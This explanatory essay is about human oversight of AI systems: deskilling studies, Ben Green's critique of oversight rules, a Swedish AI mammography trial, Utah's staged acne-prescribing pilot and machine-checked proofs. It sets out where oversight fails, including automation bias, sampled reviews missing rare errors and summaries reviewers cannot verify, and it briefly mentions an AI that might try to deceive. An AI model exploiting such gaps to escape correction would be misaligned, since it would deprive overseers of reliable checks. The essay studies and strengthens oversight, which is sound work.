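*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested the short-term effect of AI help in randomized experiments on mathematics and reading with 1,222 people. The help improved their performance at first, but once the researchers took it away, the people who had used it did worse and gave up more easily than those who had worked alone. The effect appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes. People don't forget arithmetic that quickly, so the experiments probably measured a loss of willingness to struggle with a problem rather than a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes a similar point, that results like these don't establish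 a lasting decline.

The best-known evidence of a longer-term decline in skill comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun routinely using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics replied that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The number of adenomas found per procedure also didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

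In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later performance was more closely linked to how much independent reasoning they kept doing than to how often they asked AI for help. A hospital could apply this by having its doctors do some cases without AI every month. This would take up some of the time that AI saves, but it would also show whether the doctors' skills were slipping.

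### Green's case against oversight rules

If people are this unreliable as checkers, a rule requiring a human check could do more harm than having no rule. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), after surveying 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, yet the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable because a person is supposedly there to correct them. He also argued that the policies let agencies and software sellers shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

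In one of his examples, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the program worked. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed the use of such scores, partly because judges would receive written warnings about them and would still decide the sentence. But if judges can't tell when a score is wrong, their discretion gives defendants little protection.

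Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price share much of his scepticism. They criticize lawmakers for adding a person to make up for whatever an algorithm does badly, without asking whether a person can do it well in that position. But they point out that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a human might have. A benefits officer who never overturns decisions could still explain them to applicants and pass on appeals. Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine, including the reviewer's workload and training.

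Green could reply that a kind official who can't change anything is what makes a bad system look respectable. That is fair when the official has no power, but less convincing when an appeal goes to someone with the time and authority to decide the case afresh. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also accepts that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives, and he looks for institutions to check them.

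The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) has accepted part of the criticism, warning that simply adding a person doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be a way to avoid accountability. Green's demand for evidence seems the strongest part of his case. It applies equally to anyone who wants to remove the human, because dismissing reviewers who miss most errors wouldn't correct the errors they miss.

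### Changing the radiologist's job

Breast cancer screening offers evidence of how badly human oversight can go when it is arranged carelessly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 82.3 per cent when it was right. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

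A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women changed how radiologists worked instead of just showing them the software's assessment. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

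Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Of the cancers diagnosed, screening caught 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the group with two radiologists and no AI, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The rate of cancers between screenings matters because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding more of those isn't a benefit.

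Interim results had shown a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Most of the cut came from giving fewer mammograms a second reading. If one mammogram in ten goes to two readers and the rest go to one, the average falls from 2 readings to 1.1, a cut of 45 per cent.

The trial is good evidence that this arrangement is better than the old one, and suggests that people work well with AI when it directs their attention where it is most needed. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds.

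### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah is testing a different approach, in which people check an AI system less as it builds up a record. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

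The patient numbers give a rough idea of what each stage can establish. If a doctor finds no serious errors in *n* patients, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*:

after 100 patients: 3 / 100 = 3 per cent

after 500 patients: 3 / 500 = 0.6 per cent

This assumes that the doctor notices every error. A doctor who noticed only half of them would have to double both limits, so automation bias in the early stages would make the later stages less safe. One precaution would be to include a few prescriptions with known mistakes and count how many the doctor catches.

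Checking a weekly sample is a good way to detect common problems but not rare ones. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor checked 20 at random, an error affecting one patient in a thousand would turn up in the sample about once a year. Finding it that rarely may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for a drug that could stop someone's heart.

### Checking work that nobody can follow

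*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that human review becomes incoherent when an AI takes over the analysis itself. To find a mistake, the reviewer has to know the right answer already or work it out independently. A doctor can at least judge whether an acne prescription makes sense, but an officer who hasn't read ten thousand seized messages can't tell what an AI's summary of them has left out. Reading them would use up the time the AI was supposed to save.

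Some work is much easier to check than to do, although many summaries and reports are not. For example, finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number can be practically impossible, but a computer can instantly check a proposed answer by multiplying the two primes.

Machine-checked proof lets people verify reasoning that no person could follow in full. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to get through the 17 million lines of Claude's Riemann proof. A fairly small program at the core of Lean checks every step instead, and other people can confirm the result with their own checkers. As long as the checker is sound, the check works regardless of how the AI found the proof or whether it tried to deceive anyone.

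People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, which can be harder than it sounds. For counting numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 because they can't be negative, so a careless statement about subtraction may be true in Lean but false in the sense intended. Reviewers also need to look for extra assumptions that would make the theorem trivial. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so a mathematician can check those by eye and let the machine check the millions of others.

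Software engineers can use the same method. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that the core of the seL4 operating system does what its specification requires. Chip makers also use formal proofs to check circuits. But specifications of real systems are longer than the Riemann hypothesis, and they can leave out something important. Researchers had proved that WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi, exchanged its keys securely. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 by tricking devices into reinstalling a key they were already using. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover when a device should install a key.

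Other fields have weaker checks. A timetabling program can confirm that no teacher has two classes at once, but not that the timetable suits the people who use it. Tests can show that a program works on the cases somebody thought of. A chemist can reliably check a molecule that an AI proposed by making it and measuring what it does, but this may take months. Hiring, sentencing and most medical decisions have no comparable check, because the right answer becomes clear only much later or people disagree about what it is.

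Even in those fields, software can check some parts of the work. A court filing may cite fifty earlier cases, and a program can check whether each case exists and contains the quoted words. A lawyer then has more time to consider whether the cases support the argument, which no program can yet certify.
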